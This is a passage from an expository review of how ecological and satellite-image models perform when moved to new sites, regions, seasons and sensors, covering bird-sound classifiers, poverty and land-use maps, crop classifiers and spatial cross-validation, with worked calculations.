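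Hamer and colleagues also compared the effects of recording conditions and species mix. The mix determines which other birds the network has to tell a species apart from. When they selected Xeno-Canto clips to match the species mix of field recordings from Pennsylvania, the score fell less than it did on the field recordings themselves, so recording conditions mattered more on average. The score did not drop for the chestnut-sided warbler, but it dropped for the American goldfinch because of the recording conditions and for the scarlet tanager because of the change in species mix.

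*BirdSet* (Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues, 2024) contains about 528,000 Xeno-Canto recordings for training and more than 400 hours of annotated field recordings for testing. Its comparison leaves out BirdNET, whose training data may include some of the test recordings. The table uses the newest published comparison, from Chasmai and colleagues, and adds average precision for Perch 2.0. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, so it is low if many false detections rank above true ones.

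| Test recordings | Species | Perch 1.0, AUROC | Perch 2.0, AUROC | MetaPerch, AUROC | Perch 2.0, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 132 | 0.700 | 0.786 | 0.801 | 0.232 |
| Hawai'i | 25 | 0.760 | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.380 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 89 | 0.900 | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.403 |
| Sierra Nevada | 56 | 0.830 | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.341 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 21 | 0.860 | 0.915 | 0.909 | 0.533 |
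| New York State | 81 | 0.910 | 0.973 | 0.971 | 0.469 |
| Europe | 51 | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.937 | 0.661 |
| Average | | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.431 |

Perch has improved at every site, most in Hawai'i. Peru is still the hardest site, which Rauch and colleagues attribute to its many overlapping calls and to local background noise that is rare in the training clips. Average precision is much lower than AUROC, largely because each species calls rarely.

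During training, MetaPerch also learns to predict a recording's location, season and background species. Adding these tasks to the same network raised its AUROC by an average of 0.025 in Peru, in Hawai'i, and in Colombia and Costa Rica, which have few training clips, and by 0.006 elsewhere. On WABAD, a worldwide collection of field recordings, MetaPerch scored 0.946 and Perch 2.0 scored 0.924. WABAD is easier in one respect, because a network that recognises the region can rule out most of the world's birds without identifying the call. In deserts, however, the extra tasks lowered the AUROC by 0.024.

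### BirdNET in the field

BirdNET gives each species a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every three-second window of audio. In *Hearing to the Unseen*, it worked well for two European forest birds, with a precision of 92.6% for the coal tit and 87.8% for the short-toed treecreeper. It detected the coal tit in 90.5% of the recordings in which people had heard it, and the treecreeper in 98.4%. Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) conclude in *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* that it can match experts in a European city, although they tested it at only one site in Munich.

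Precision was lower for three tropical wrens in *Living Together, Singing Together*, at 72.4%, 76.4% and 84%. Most of the errors had low scores. Across the three species, 61% of the checked detections with scores between 0.1 and 0.5 were correct, compared with 90.9% of those above 0.5.

The largest of these evaluations, *Large-scale avian vocalization detection delivers reliable global biodiversity insights*, used 152,376 hours of recordings from Norway, Taiwan, Costa Rica and Brazil. BirdNET detected 379 species with scores above 0.80, and the researchers assessed the 136 species that had more than 50 detections. In *We must not fool ourselves*, de Araújo (2024) objected that this left only 16 species from Brazil and 19 from Costa Rica. Sethi, Bick and colleagues (2024) replied in *Reply to Araújo* that they had not claimed to survey whole bird communities. The 136 species account for 99.5%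 of the detections, so the study is good evidence about common birds. It gives almost no evidence of BirdNET's accuracy on the other 243 species, which had fewer than 12 detections each on average.

False detections do the most damage to a species list when the species is rarely detected. *A bird species occurrence dataset from passive audio recordings* describes a survey of Gothenburg in which BirdNET reported 206 species at a threshold of 0.85. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 added 15 species, but an ornithologist found that all of those detections were false. The ornithologist also checked 442 one-minute recordings for nine lower-scoring species that seemed likely to live at the sites, and found no true detections. Fairbairn and colleagues advise checking by ear any species with ten or fewer detections.

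### Setting a threshold for each species

BirdNET's score roughly measures how well a sound matches the training examples of a species. It is not the probability that the bird is there, which also depends on how common the species is at the site and what else there sounds like it. If the species is absent, every detection of it is false, even one with a high score.

Clapp, Tingley and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological Distributions*, show how much the right threshold varies. They ran BirdNET on 18,568 hours of recordings from 185 sites in Olympic National Park in Washington State. For each of 29 species, an expert listened to 200 detections, and the team calculated the score at which a detection had a 95% chance of being correct. Five of the species show the range:

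| Species | Threshold | Detections before | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-breasted nuthatch | 0.022 | 660,600 | 100% |
| Dark-eyed junco | 0.116 | 241,368 | 90% |
| Pacific wren | 0.420 | 1,524,842 | 67% |
| Townsend's warbler | 0.872 | 818,191 | 6% |
| Rufous hummingbird | 0.995 | 2,945 | 0.2% |

A common threshold of 0.5 would discard many correct juncos and still let through many false Townsend's warblers.

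The calculation is simple enough to follow with invented numbers. Suppose an ecologist checks 200 detections of one species at site A, 50 at each of four scores, and does the same at site B, where the insects are louder:

| BirdNET score | Correct at site A (of 50) | Correct at site B (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 33 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 46 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 49 | 45 |

Logistic regression fits a smooth curve to these results:

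p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·s))),

where s is the score and p is the probability that the detection is correct. At site A the best fit is a = −2.6 and b = 8.3. Setting p to 0.95 and solving for s gives the threshold:

s = (ln(0.95 / 0.05) − a) / b = (2.94 + 2.6) / 8.3 = 0.67.

At site B the best fit is a = −3.7 and b = 7.3, which gives a threshold of 0.91. If the ecologist used site A's threshold at site B, a detection that only just passed would have a 77% chance of being correct instead of 95%.

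Even 200 checks leave much uncertainty. Only five of the 100 detections with scores of 0.6 or 0.8 at site A were wrong, and the 95% interval for its threshold runs from about 0.57 to 0.77. The threshold for site B is higher than any score the ecologist checked, so it depends on the curve keeping the same shape above those scores. Clapp and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing some of their 200 clips from scores above 0.95. The work took about five and a half hours per species.

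Checking a sample of detections at every site takes a lot of work, but some teams do it. In *Phenological shifts of low-latitude frogs over 15 years*, researchers used a version of BirdNET retrained on frog calls. They checked 200 detections per species at each site and set separate thresholds. Spreading one sample across the conditions in the survey takes less work. In *Combining acoustic survey and citizen science data yields enhanced species distribution models*, a study in the Peruvian Amazon, the team took up to 30 detections of each species from every 10-metre band of elevation.

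Accuracy can also change during the year, as birds switch from songs to calls and leaves grow. Clapp and colleagues found that, for 8 of their 29 species, adding the date improved predictions of which detections were correct. The 95% threshold removed most of the false detections behind this pattern.

The right threshold depends on the question. Clapp and colleagues wanted to know how often birds called over the season, so a few errors among thousands of detections did little harm. A survey of where a species lives needs a stricter threshold, because one false detection can make an empty site look occupied, as with camera traps. In a study of forest owls, *Divergent responses of native predators to severe wildfire and biological invasion*, the researchers therefore set thresholds to keep the false-positive rate below 1% per week, which meant reviewing at least 200 hours of sound per species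 each year.

Checking BirdNET's detections cannot reveal the calls it missed. To measure sensitivity, someone has to listen to recordings chosen without regard to BirdNET's output. *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities* used 50 random two-minute recordings for this, in addition to 60 checked detections for each of 20 species. Clapp and colleagues did not measure sensitivity, but they point out that a strict threshold in effect shrinks the area surveyed around the microphone. A site where trees muffle calls more can therefore seem to have fewer birds than another site only because its microphone covers a smaller area.

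## Land-use and wealth estimates from satellite images across regions and years

Satellites photograph every country, so images are plentiful, but labels are scarce because someone has to work out what each building is for or ask households what they own. Models learn from the places and years that have labels, but governments and aid agencies want maps of the rest.

Labels are often scarcest where these maps are most needed. In most African countries, at least four years pass between national surveys of household consumption or wealth. Koh and colleagues cite a count of seven countries that had either never held such a survey or had gone more than ten years between surveys.

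### What changes from one image to the next

A clinic may have a metal roof in one country and a concrete one in another, and a neighbourhood can change completely in ten years. Vegetation differs between climates and seasons. When the sun is low, shadows are longer and the ground looks darker. Mocharla and Patel (2026) explain in *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* that temperature, rain, sunlight and soil water all affect the light and radar signals that satellites record.

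Satellites differ in the bands of colour they measure, the angles from which they photograph the ground and their resolution. One pixel in a Landsat image covers 30 by 30 metres, so it can blend a house, its yard and the road outside. Images from some commercial satellites have pixels less than a metre wide, which are small enough to show the house separately.

The embeddings of foundation models for satellite images can contain information about weather and soil moisture, much as those of pathology models contain information about the hospital. Mocharla and Patel tested how well a linear model could predict temperature, rain, sunlight, air pressure and soil water from the embeddings of 11 models. It explained 64% of the variation on average with TerraMind's embeddings, but none with those of three other models. This information can be useful, for example in mapping crops, but a classifier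 could also use it as a shortcut if most training images of one land use came from the rainy season.

### Land use in Africa after 2016

The land-use dataset in WILDS comes from Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of high-resolution images. Each image shows one of 62 kinds of building or land, such as a shopping mall, a school or a road bridge. Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on 76,863 images from before 2013. They tested it on images of other locations, some from the same years and some from 2016 or later. The training and test images cover the same five world regions.

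| Region | Accuracy, images from before 2013 | Accuracy, images from 2016 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

Accuracy in Africa went from second-highest among the regions to by far the lowest. Overall accuracy fell by less than 7 percentage points, partly because few of the images are from Africa. A shortage of training images cannot fully explain Africa's drop, since Oceania also had very few and still had the highest accuracy. Koh and colleagues suspect that buildings in Oceania look more like those in regions with plenty of data, and that Africa changed more during the period.

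In a mixed-to-test comparison like the one for wheat, half the training images came from 2013 to 2018. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so the shift accounts for about 16 points. The worst region was still almost 9 points below the overall accuracy of 57.4%.

The mix of buildings may explain some of Africa's low score. African images show many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere. Koh and colleagues found no similarly large change between the earlier and later years, but a change within Africa would hardly affect that comparison, because so few of the images come from Africa.

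New satellites do not seem to be the main cause of the decline. WorldView-3 began service in 2014, but accuracy fell gradually over the years, with no sharp drop when its images arrived. On images from 2017, the last year in the test, overall accuracy was 48.1% with the original training set and 54.3% with the mixed one. As with tissue slides, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO did not help, and their accuracy in the worst region was 30.0% to 31.7%.

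### Wealth in countries absent from training

PovertyMap, another WILDS dataset, covers 19,669 places in 23 African countries. The label is an asset index, which summarises survey answers about what households own. A network predicts this index from a Landsat image about 7 kilometres wide and the brightness of the area's lights at night.

Koh and colleagues trained the network on 13 or 14 countries and tested it on four or five others. They did this five times, with different test countries each time. They measured the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. For comparison, they also trained the network on the same number of images drawn from all the countries.

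| Places tested | Training countries | All places | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original training countries | 13 or 14 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| In new countries | 13 or 14 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| In those same new countries | All 23 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Leaving the test countries out of training lowered the overall correlation by 0.05 and the rural correlation by 0.14. WILDS takes the lower of the urban and rural correlations for each of five sets of test countries, then averages them. This average was 0.45 without the test countries in training and 0.60 with them. The model trained with the test countries has an extra advantage, because its training set may include villages next to the test villages, and neighbouring villages tend to be about equally wealthy.

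Wealth can also look different from one country to the next. Earlier work in Kenya and Uganda used thatched and metal roofs to tell poorer households from richer ones, but a metal roof may indicate poverty elsewhere. Crop health depends on climate as well as farmers' wealth. Night lights are uniformly faint or absent in many rural areas, but they still contain some information. Without them, the rural correlation in new countries fell by a further 0.06.

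To protect privacy, the surveys move the recorded location of rural places by up to 10 kilometres. Some images may therefore not show the surveyed village, so even an excellent model would make errors in this test. This lowers the rural scores for both training sets, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

### Why urban and rural places need separate scores

Towns are richer than villages on average and easy to recognise from above, so a model can get a high overall correlation just by telling them apart. Suppose half the places are towns with an average wealth of 1 and half are villages with an average of −1, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.75. A model that predicts 1 for every town and −1 for every village has a correlation of

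1 / √(1² + 0.75²) = 0.80.

That is about the same as the real network's overall correlation, but this model cannot tell which villages are poorest.

When predicted wealth correlates only weakly with actual wealth in rural areas, aid based on the predictions misses more of the poorest villages, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a programme can help 200 of 1,000 villages and picks those with the lowest predicted wealth. If actual and predicted wealth follow a joint normal distribution, the programme would reach about 99 of the 200 poorest villages at a correlation of 0.60 and about 82 at 0.45. Choosing villages at random would reach about 40.

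Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, audited satellite-based wealth estimates in ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Peru and the United States. They trained a separate model for each country and tested it on other places in the same country. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth rankings was 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries, but 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones. The models were therefore weaker within each group even without being moved to a new country. They ranked rural places more accurately than urban ones in seven of the ten countries.

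The models also overestimated rural wealth and underestimated urban wealth. Minimising squared error often causes this because it pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. When Aiken and colleagues simulated national programmes for the poorest 20% of places, this error tended to leave rural areas with too little aid in countries where poverty is mainly rural. In countries with more urban poverty, the maps could miss poor urban places because they looked too rich. Correcting urban and rural predictions separately helped in some countries, but only with reliable information about which places were urban.

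A map with such errors may still be better than what a government already has, since many governments have no local poverty data. Smythe and Blumenstock (2022), in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, found that detailed maps could improve the targeting of cash transfers in Nigeria.

In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) used satellite and mobile phone data to rank 13,985 small administrative areas in Sri Lanka. They kept whole groups of neighbouring areas out of training. Their model found 83% of the poorest quarter of areas, while ranking by night lights alone found 45%. The 83% may be somewhat high, because they could not establish whether the network that processed the satellite images had learned from labels in the test areas. Errors were 10.8% larger in areas whose wealth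 differed sharply from their neighbours', such as a poor community in a rich district.

The choice of label adds another error. Algama and colleagues used an asset index, as PovertyMap does, and compared it with an official estimate of consumption poverty for 331 larger divisions. Only 17 of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by assets. A programme meant for the 25 poorest divisions by consumption would therefore miss eight of them if it chose the 25 poorest from a map of assets, even a perfect one.

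*Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) warns that even a model with an R² above 0.75 can make errors too large for aid programmes that use a cut-off. An R² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is half the standard deviation of wealth. The paper trains a model to give a range for each place instead of a single figure. An agency could then act on the clear cases and send surveyors to places whose range crosses the cut-off.

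### EarthShift and geospatial foundation models

Geospatial foundation models learn from large collections of mostly unlabeled satellite images, so one might expect them to be prepared for new places and sensors. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight of these models on 11 tasks and five kinds of shift, including changes of region, period and sensor. Each task paired a dataset similar to the training data with one that differed in a chosen way.

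In *EarthShift*, models pretrained on satellite images did around 20% worse out of distribution, whatever their size, design or training method. (The paper's first abstract gave a range of 15% to 20%.) Vision models pretrained on ordinary images were about as robust, and so were models trained only on the labelled data for each task. Pretraining on satellite images may still raise scores both in and out of distribution, but it did not reduce the gap between them.

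Doerksen and Kerner rank the models by an effective robustness score, ρ, which they report as a percentage. The idea comes from research on ordinary photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) argues that a robustness measure should take baseline accuracy into account, since models that do better in distribution usually do better out of distribution too. In its original form, the score is

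ρ = A_out − β(A_in),

where A_in and A_out are a model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and β(A_in) is the out-of-distribution accuracy that ordinary models with the same A_in typically reach. Suppose ordinary models with 80% in distribution get 60% out of distribution, and those with 90% get 72%. A model with scores of 90% and 74% has an effective robustness of 2 points. One with 80% and 66% has 6 points, although its accuracy at new sites is lower. The score therefore shows whether a model resists a shift unusually well, but a user who has to choose a model also needs its actual out-of-distribution accuracy.

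No model in EarthShift always ranked first. With full fine-tuning, the top three each ranked first for one or two kinds of shift. *RSPDBench* (2026) points out that such shifts usually change several things at once, so the cause of a failure is hard to find. A new region, for example, can bring different buildings, weather and categories.

*GeoCrossBench* tested models on images from new satellites. The best existing remote-sensing models did not outperform DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, but a new model introduced in the paper did. All the models' performance fell by 5% to 25% when they received additional colour bands absent from training.

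### Damage after floods and hurricanes

After a disaster, relief agencies want to find damaged buildings quickly and have no time to label new images and retrain a model. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) tested six detectors on images of flooded areas in India and the United States and of the aftermath of four hurricanes. The detectors had to draw a box around each building and label it damaged or undamaged. In a separate test, they had to find 16 kinds of object in three climate zones.

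The table shows mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, for Grounding DINO, one of the strongest detectors. This version of the score also requires the boxes to fit closely, so it is low even for good detectors. Within each row, the test images are the same and only the training data differ.

| Test images | Trained on the same zone or event | Trained on one other | Trained on all the others |
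|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical zone | 12.9 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Dry zone | 10.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Temperate zone | 13.1 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Floods in India | 6.7 | 3.3 | – |
| Floods in the United States | 31.3 | 10.8 | – |
| Hurricane Florence | 39.3 | 17.4 | 28.2 |
| Hurricane Michael | 24.2 | 9.3 | 12.8 |
| Hurricane Harvey | 31.0 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Training on another country's floods cut the score by half or more. An older detector, Faster R-CNN, fell further, from 25.5 to 1.8 on the American floods. Training on several hurricanes helped greatly for Florence but only slightly for Harvey. Some of the gain may come from having more training images, not more varied ones. Training on the other two zones worked just as well in the dry zone, possibly because the dry zone has the smallest training set of the three.

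Hurricane Matthew is a different problem, because the detectors did badly even after training on images of the same storm. Al-Emadi and colleagues suspect label errors and class imbalance. The share of damaged buildings in the training images also varies, from 21% for Florence to 82% for Matthew, so a detector trained on one storm may predict far too much or too little damage after another.

### Soil, biomass and mammals in Africa

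In *MMEarth-Bench*, Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) tested eight pretrained models on five environmental tasks. The models had to estimate plant biomass and three soil properties, and predict which of 100 mammal species live in an area. Each location came with 12 kinds of data, including optical and radar images, elevation, rainfall and temperature. Gordon and colleagues kept all of Africa out of training because field measurements there are often scarce and a real user might apply a model trained elsewhere.

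All eight models struggled to generalise to Africa. Pretraining helped when labels were few, but with enough labels a model trained from random weights was competitive.

Gordon and colleagues reversed part of the drop using data that require no fieldwork. During training, the network learns both its main task and how to reconstruct all 12 kinds of data from the ones it receives as input. At a new location, it reconstructs the data again, and the software adjusts the network to reduce the reconstruction errors before the network makes its prediction. This can improve results for every model and task, in Africa and elsewhere. However, a network that reconstructs rainfall or elevation well may still estimate soil nitrogen poorly, especially if the relationship between them differs in Africa.

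### Confident errors

A map would be safer to use if the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 16 networks on nine datasets, using simulated cloud and other image defects. They measured calibration by sorting predictions into groups with similar confidence and calculating

expected calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

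where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. If a model is 90% confident in every prediction but only 50% of them are correct, the error is 0.40.

On two datasets where every model received the same three colour bands, the average calibration error on clear images was 0.023 for geospatial models and 0.024 for general ones. Under heavy simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the geospatial models and 0.25 for the general ones. The geospatial models' embeddings changed less than the general models' under the simulated defects but lost just as much useful information, which may be why the geospatial models' confidence stayed too high.

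Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was only 15%, but the models' confidence was so high that discarding uncertain predictions left nearly all of them in place. Two common remedies, rescaling the confidence and combining several models, did not counteract the loss of calibration. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

Another way to catch such errors is to check whether the location is unusual. *SHRUG-FM* (Cohrs, Osika and colleagues, 2025) combines the model's uncertainty with measures of how much an image's embedding and the local environment differ from familiar examples. In maps of land burned by wildfires, high values on these measures coincided with lower accuracy in particular environments, so a user could have a person check those areas.

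## Crop and environmental maps extended beyond their sample sites

Scientists can't measure every tree in a rainforest or visit every field in a country, so they measure some places, train a model to link the measurements to satellite images and climate data, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. To estimate the map's accuracy, they often test the model on a random part of the measurements that they left out of training. A model can do well on this test and still be useless a hundred kilometres from the nearest measurement.

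### Why a random test can mislead

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other. Two neighbouring patches of forest usually have similar soil, rainfall and history, so they hold similar amounts of wood. Researchers describe this tendency with half the average squared difference between places a distance h apart:

γ(h) = ½ × average of (z(s) − z(s + h))²,

where z(s) is the value at place s. γ is small for close pairs and rises with distance until it levels off. Beyond that distance, called the range, the value at one place no longer helps to predict the value at the other.

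Suppose surveyors have measured every square kilometre of a forest and put a random tenth of the squares in the test set. Almost every test square then borders a training square, because the chance that all eight of its neighbours are also in the test set is about one in 100 million. If neighbouring squares have a correlation of 0.8, a model that copies a neighbour's value explains 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the test. The model has learned nothing about forests, so it can't make predictions in an unsurveyed region, where there are no neighbouring values to copy. Random splits of camera-trap photos mislead for a similar reason.

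### Forest biomass in central Africa

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, using data on 11.8 million trees in five countries. They calculated the forest's biomass, the dry weight of its trees, for one-kilometre squares and had 28,225 squares left after filtering. They then trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to predict biomass from 36 satellite, climate, terrain and soil variables.

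They tested it by cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the rest. In the random version, each part was a random tenth of the squares. In the spatial version, the parts were 44 separate areas up to 150 kilometres across, slightly more than the 120-kilometre range of autocorrelation in biomass.

| Test | R² (share of variation explained) | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
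|---|---|---|
| Random tenths | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Separate areas | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

Squares near the edge of a test area can still be close to training squares, so Ploton and colleagues also tested one square at a time, after removing all training data within a chosen distance of it. R² was 0.50 with no data removed, about 0.15 when they removed data within 50 kilometres, and practically zero when the distance exceeded 100 kilometres.

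A second model, which received only each square's coordinates, did about as well as the full model at every distance. The full model's 36 variables seem to have helped mainly by indicating where each square was. When Ploton and colleagues used these variables to predict a square's location, the typical error was only 25 kilometres. A model that can locate a square this well can assign it roughly the biomass of its neighbours, even if the satellite images contain no information about biomass.

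Modellers often check for spatial patterns in a model's errors, but that check would have missed the problem here. The errors in the random test showed no spatial pattern because the model's predictions already included it. The problem extends beyond forests. A published world map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) had an R² of 0.86 in a random test, and a model using only coordinates reached 0.80 on the same data.

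These results do not rule out mapping biomass from space. The satellite variables were ten-year summaries from one sensor, which becomes insensitive to biomass in dense forest. Newer radar and laser instruments may do much better.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that accuracy should be estimated from a probability sample, in which every square on the map has a known, non-zero chance of selection. They define accuracy as the map's average error over all its squares. Some of the sampled squares will lie next to training data, but so do many squares on the map, and excluding them would bias the estimate. Spatial autocorrelation does not invalidate the estimate, because random selection makes the sample representative regardless of how close its squares are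 to the training data.

They showed this in a part of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 kilometres. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate the real error everywhere. Then they drew 500 training squares, trained a random forest and estimated its error in several ways. They repeated this 500 times each for evenly spaced, randomly scattered and clustered squares. A separate random sample gave the right error on average. Random cross-validation was nearly right for the first two layouts but underestimated the error when the squares were clustered. Spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in all three layouts.

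The clustered layout is the most relevant to central Africa, where the data came from logging concessions separated by large unsurveyed gaps. The simulation by Wadoux and colleagues therefore suggests that the R² of 0.53 was too high for that map as a whole, even if 0.14 was too low.

Both sides can be right because they are estimating different things. Suppose a model's typical error is 50 tonnes per hectare close to training data and 80 far from it. If 90% of the mapped area is close, the error over the whole map is

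√(0.9 × 50² + 0.1 × 80²) = 54.

When most of the mapped area is close to the sample sites, the random cross-validation estimate of about 50 is nearly right for the whole map, and the spatial cross-validation estimate of about 80 is far too high. If only 20% of the area is close, the error over the whole map is 75, so the spatial estimate is more accurate. Someone who plans to use the model in an unsurveyed country needs the spatial estimate in either case.

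Wadoux and colleagues also object that removing a whole area from the training data can remove every example of its climate, so the test may combine distance with unfamiliar conditions. This objection applies to transfer as well. Ploton and colleagues partly guarded against this in the one-square-at-a-time test by discarding any test square whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, though squares with an unusual combination of ordinary values could still remain in the test.

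A probability sample is the best choice where surveyors can collect one, including in a new region. But it is often too expensive or comes too late, since the decision to use a model in a region usually precedes any fieldwork there. Spatial cross-validation is then a reasonable substitute if the distances between training and test sites match those between the training sites and the places where the model will be used. Ploton and colleagues also used the relationship between distance and R² to map where their predictions could be trusted, which is more useful to a reader of the map than a single average.

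### Groundwater pollution at a site left out of training

Coal-fired power stations store ash that can leak metals into groundwater. Karim, Nojabaei and Foroutan (2026), in *An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard*, studied four such sites in Virginia. For each monitoring well, they divided each metal's concentration by a reference limit and added the ratios. They interpolated these totals between the wells, then labelled the lowest quarter of each site "lower hazard" and the rest "higher hazard". They trained a random forest to predict the label from 65 satellite and environmental variables.

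| Site | Accuracy, trained at the same site | Accuracy, trained at the other three | Accuracy of always answering "higher" | Lower-hazard pixels found by the transferred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glen Lyn | 92.4% | 73.4% | 73.9% | 5 of 13,031 |
| Bremo | 76.8% | 74.9% | 74.8% | 86 of 12,601 |
| Chesterfield | 82.8% | 74.2% | 75.6% | 96 of 12,198 |
| Possum Point | 88.8% | 74.5% | 75.4% | 332 of 12,299 |

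At a new site, the model labelled almost everything as higher hazard. It therefore missed few hazardous places, but its map would not help anyone decide where to drill the next well. Five other types of classifier also transferred poorly.

The same-site scores were probably too high. Karim and colleagues separated training and test data into blocks 640 metres wide with a gap of 160 metres, but some of their variables change over much longer distances. The temperature data have one-kilometre pixels and the humidity data have pixels of about 12 kilometres. Such smooth variables can indicate where a pixel is within a site, as they did in the African forests. A model without any of the vegetation variables did about as well as the full model at two sites and better at the other two. The labels are not independent either. Tens of thousands of pixels got theirs by interpolation from at most 59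 wells per site, so a label in a test block can depend on a well in a training block.

The labels also make transfer harder than it needs to be. "Lower hazard" means the quarter of each site with the least metal. The same amount of metal can therefore count as lower hazard at one site and higher at another, and adding training sites would not fix that.

### A crop classifier on three continents

*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested a published model as many users would, by running it in new places without further training. The model is a crop version of Prithvi-EO-2.0, NASA and IBM's foundation model for satellite images, fine-tuned on about 5,000 American samples. It uses three images from different dates to assign each 30-metre pixel to one of 13 classes, such as corn, winter wheat or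 forest.

The test covered 37 areas in 12 countries. The last column gives the accuracy after Kolluru and colleagues merged three pairs of classes that the model often confused: forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other".

| Region | Areas | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Accuracy with merged classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 64.6% | 0.34 | 66.6% |
| South America | 7 | 55.2% | 0.19 | 66.3% |
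| Canada | 9 | 45.7% | 0.16 | 64.9% |
| Europe | 9 | 40.2% | 0.25 | 44.2% |

With the merged classes, accuracy in South America and Canada is nearly as high as in the United States, so much of the gap came from a few confusions between classes, not all of them involving crops. However, merging classes can never lower accuracy, and the map loses distinctions such as that between forest and wetland. Kolluru and colleagues also chose which classes to merge using results from these same areas. Accuracy in Europe remains far lower even with merged classes. Some of the errors there may come from the European reference map, which is only about 80% accurate.

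The timing of the images matters a great deal. Crops can look alike on any one date, and a model tells them apart by when they turn green, ripen and disappear. At eight places, Kolluru and colleagues compared images from the local growing season with images from the wrong part of the year. Five of the places show the range:

| Place | Accuracy, right season | Accuracy, wrong season | Confidence, right season | Confidence, wrong season |
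|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 84.4% | 35.9% | 84.6% | 76.0% |
| Urbana, Illinois | 76.1% | 10.2% | 77.9% | 56.5% |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 69.0% | 43.3% | 74.9% | 61.9% |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 43.0% | 18.7% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 56.2% | 53.2% | 58.9% | 56.0% |

Outside the right season, F1 for crops fell to 12–19% of its right-season value. Classes recognisable on a single date, such as open water and buildings, kept 66–93% of theirs.

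Kolluru and colleagues' evidence doesn't quite support their conclusion that much of the decline in accuracy between continents is due to timing. The eight comparisons show how much badly timed images reduce accuracy at one place, but not how much of the gap between regions comes from bad timing. In Giurgiu and Thizy-les-Bourgs, accuracy was below the American average even with images from the right season.

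They also recommend a different measure of uncertainty, which involves running the model 20 times with random parts of its final stage switched off, averaging the predictions, and calculating how spread out the average is across the classes. This spread rose in the wrong season at all eight places. But the model's ordinary confidence also fell at all eight, though by less than its accuracy. The spread at Kearney in the wrong season was still lower than at six of the eight places in the right season, so a user with a single map could not tell from the spread that the season was wrong. Checking the image dates against a local crop calendar is simpler and more reliable.

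In a test of 20 areas, accuracy within the growing season was also higher when the images were further apart, averaging 48.9% at about 15 days and 59.7% at about 75 days. A government that wants a crop map early in the season therefore has to accept more errors.

Where timing and simpler classes are not enough, the model needs local training data. Kolluru and colleagues say that every successful use of a foundation model for crop mapping has relied on adapting the model with such data. One of their examples is WorldCereal, a global crop-mapping project whose team fine-tuned a foundation model called Presto on labels from around the world. But local data can be expensive to collect, and Kolluru and colleagues cite a review in which methods for adapting crop models typically needed about 3,000 labelled samples per class from the new region.

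### Predicting where a model will fail

A warning that needs no new labels would be cheaper. In 2021, Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed one called the area of applicability, the part of a map where conditions are similar enough to the training data for the model's cross-validation error to apply. The method works like this:

1. Put all the input variables on a common scale and multiply each by its importance in the model.
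2. For each new place, find the most similar training place. The distance is the difference in the weighted variables, not kilometres.
3. Divide this distance by the average distance between training places. The result is the dissimilarity index.
4. Calculate the same index for every training place, comparing it only with training places in other parts of the cross-validation.
5. Take the highest of these values, ignoring outliers, as the threshold.
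6. Exclude every new place whose index is above the threshold.

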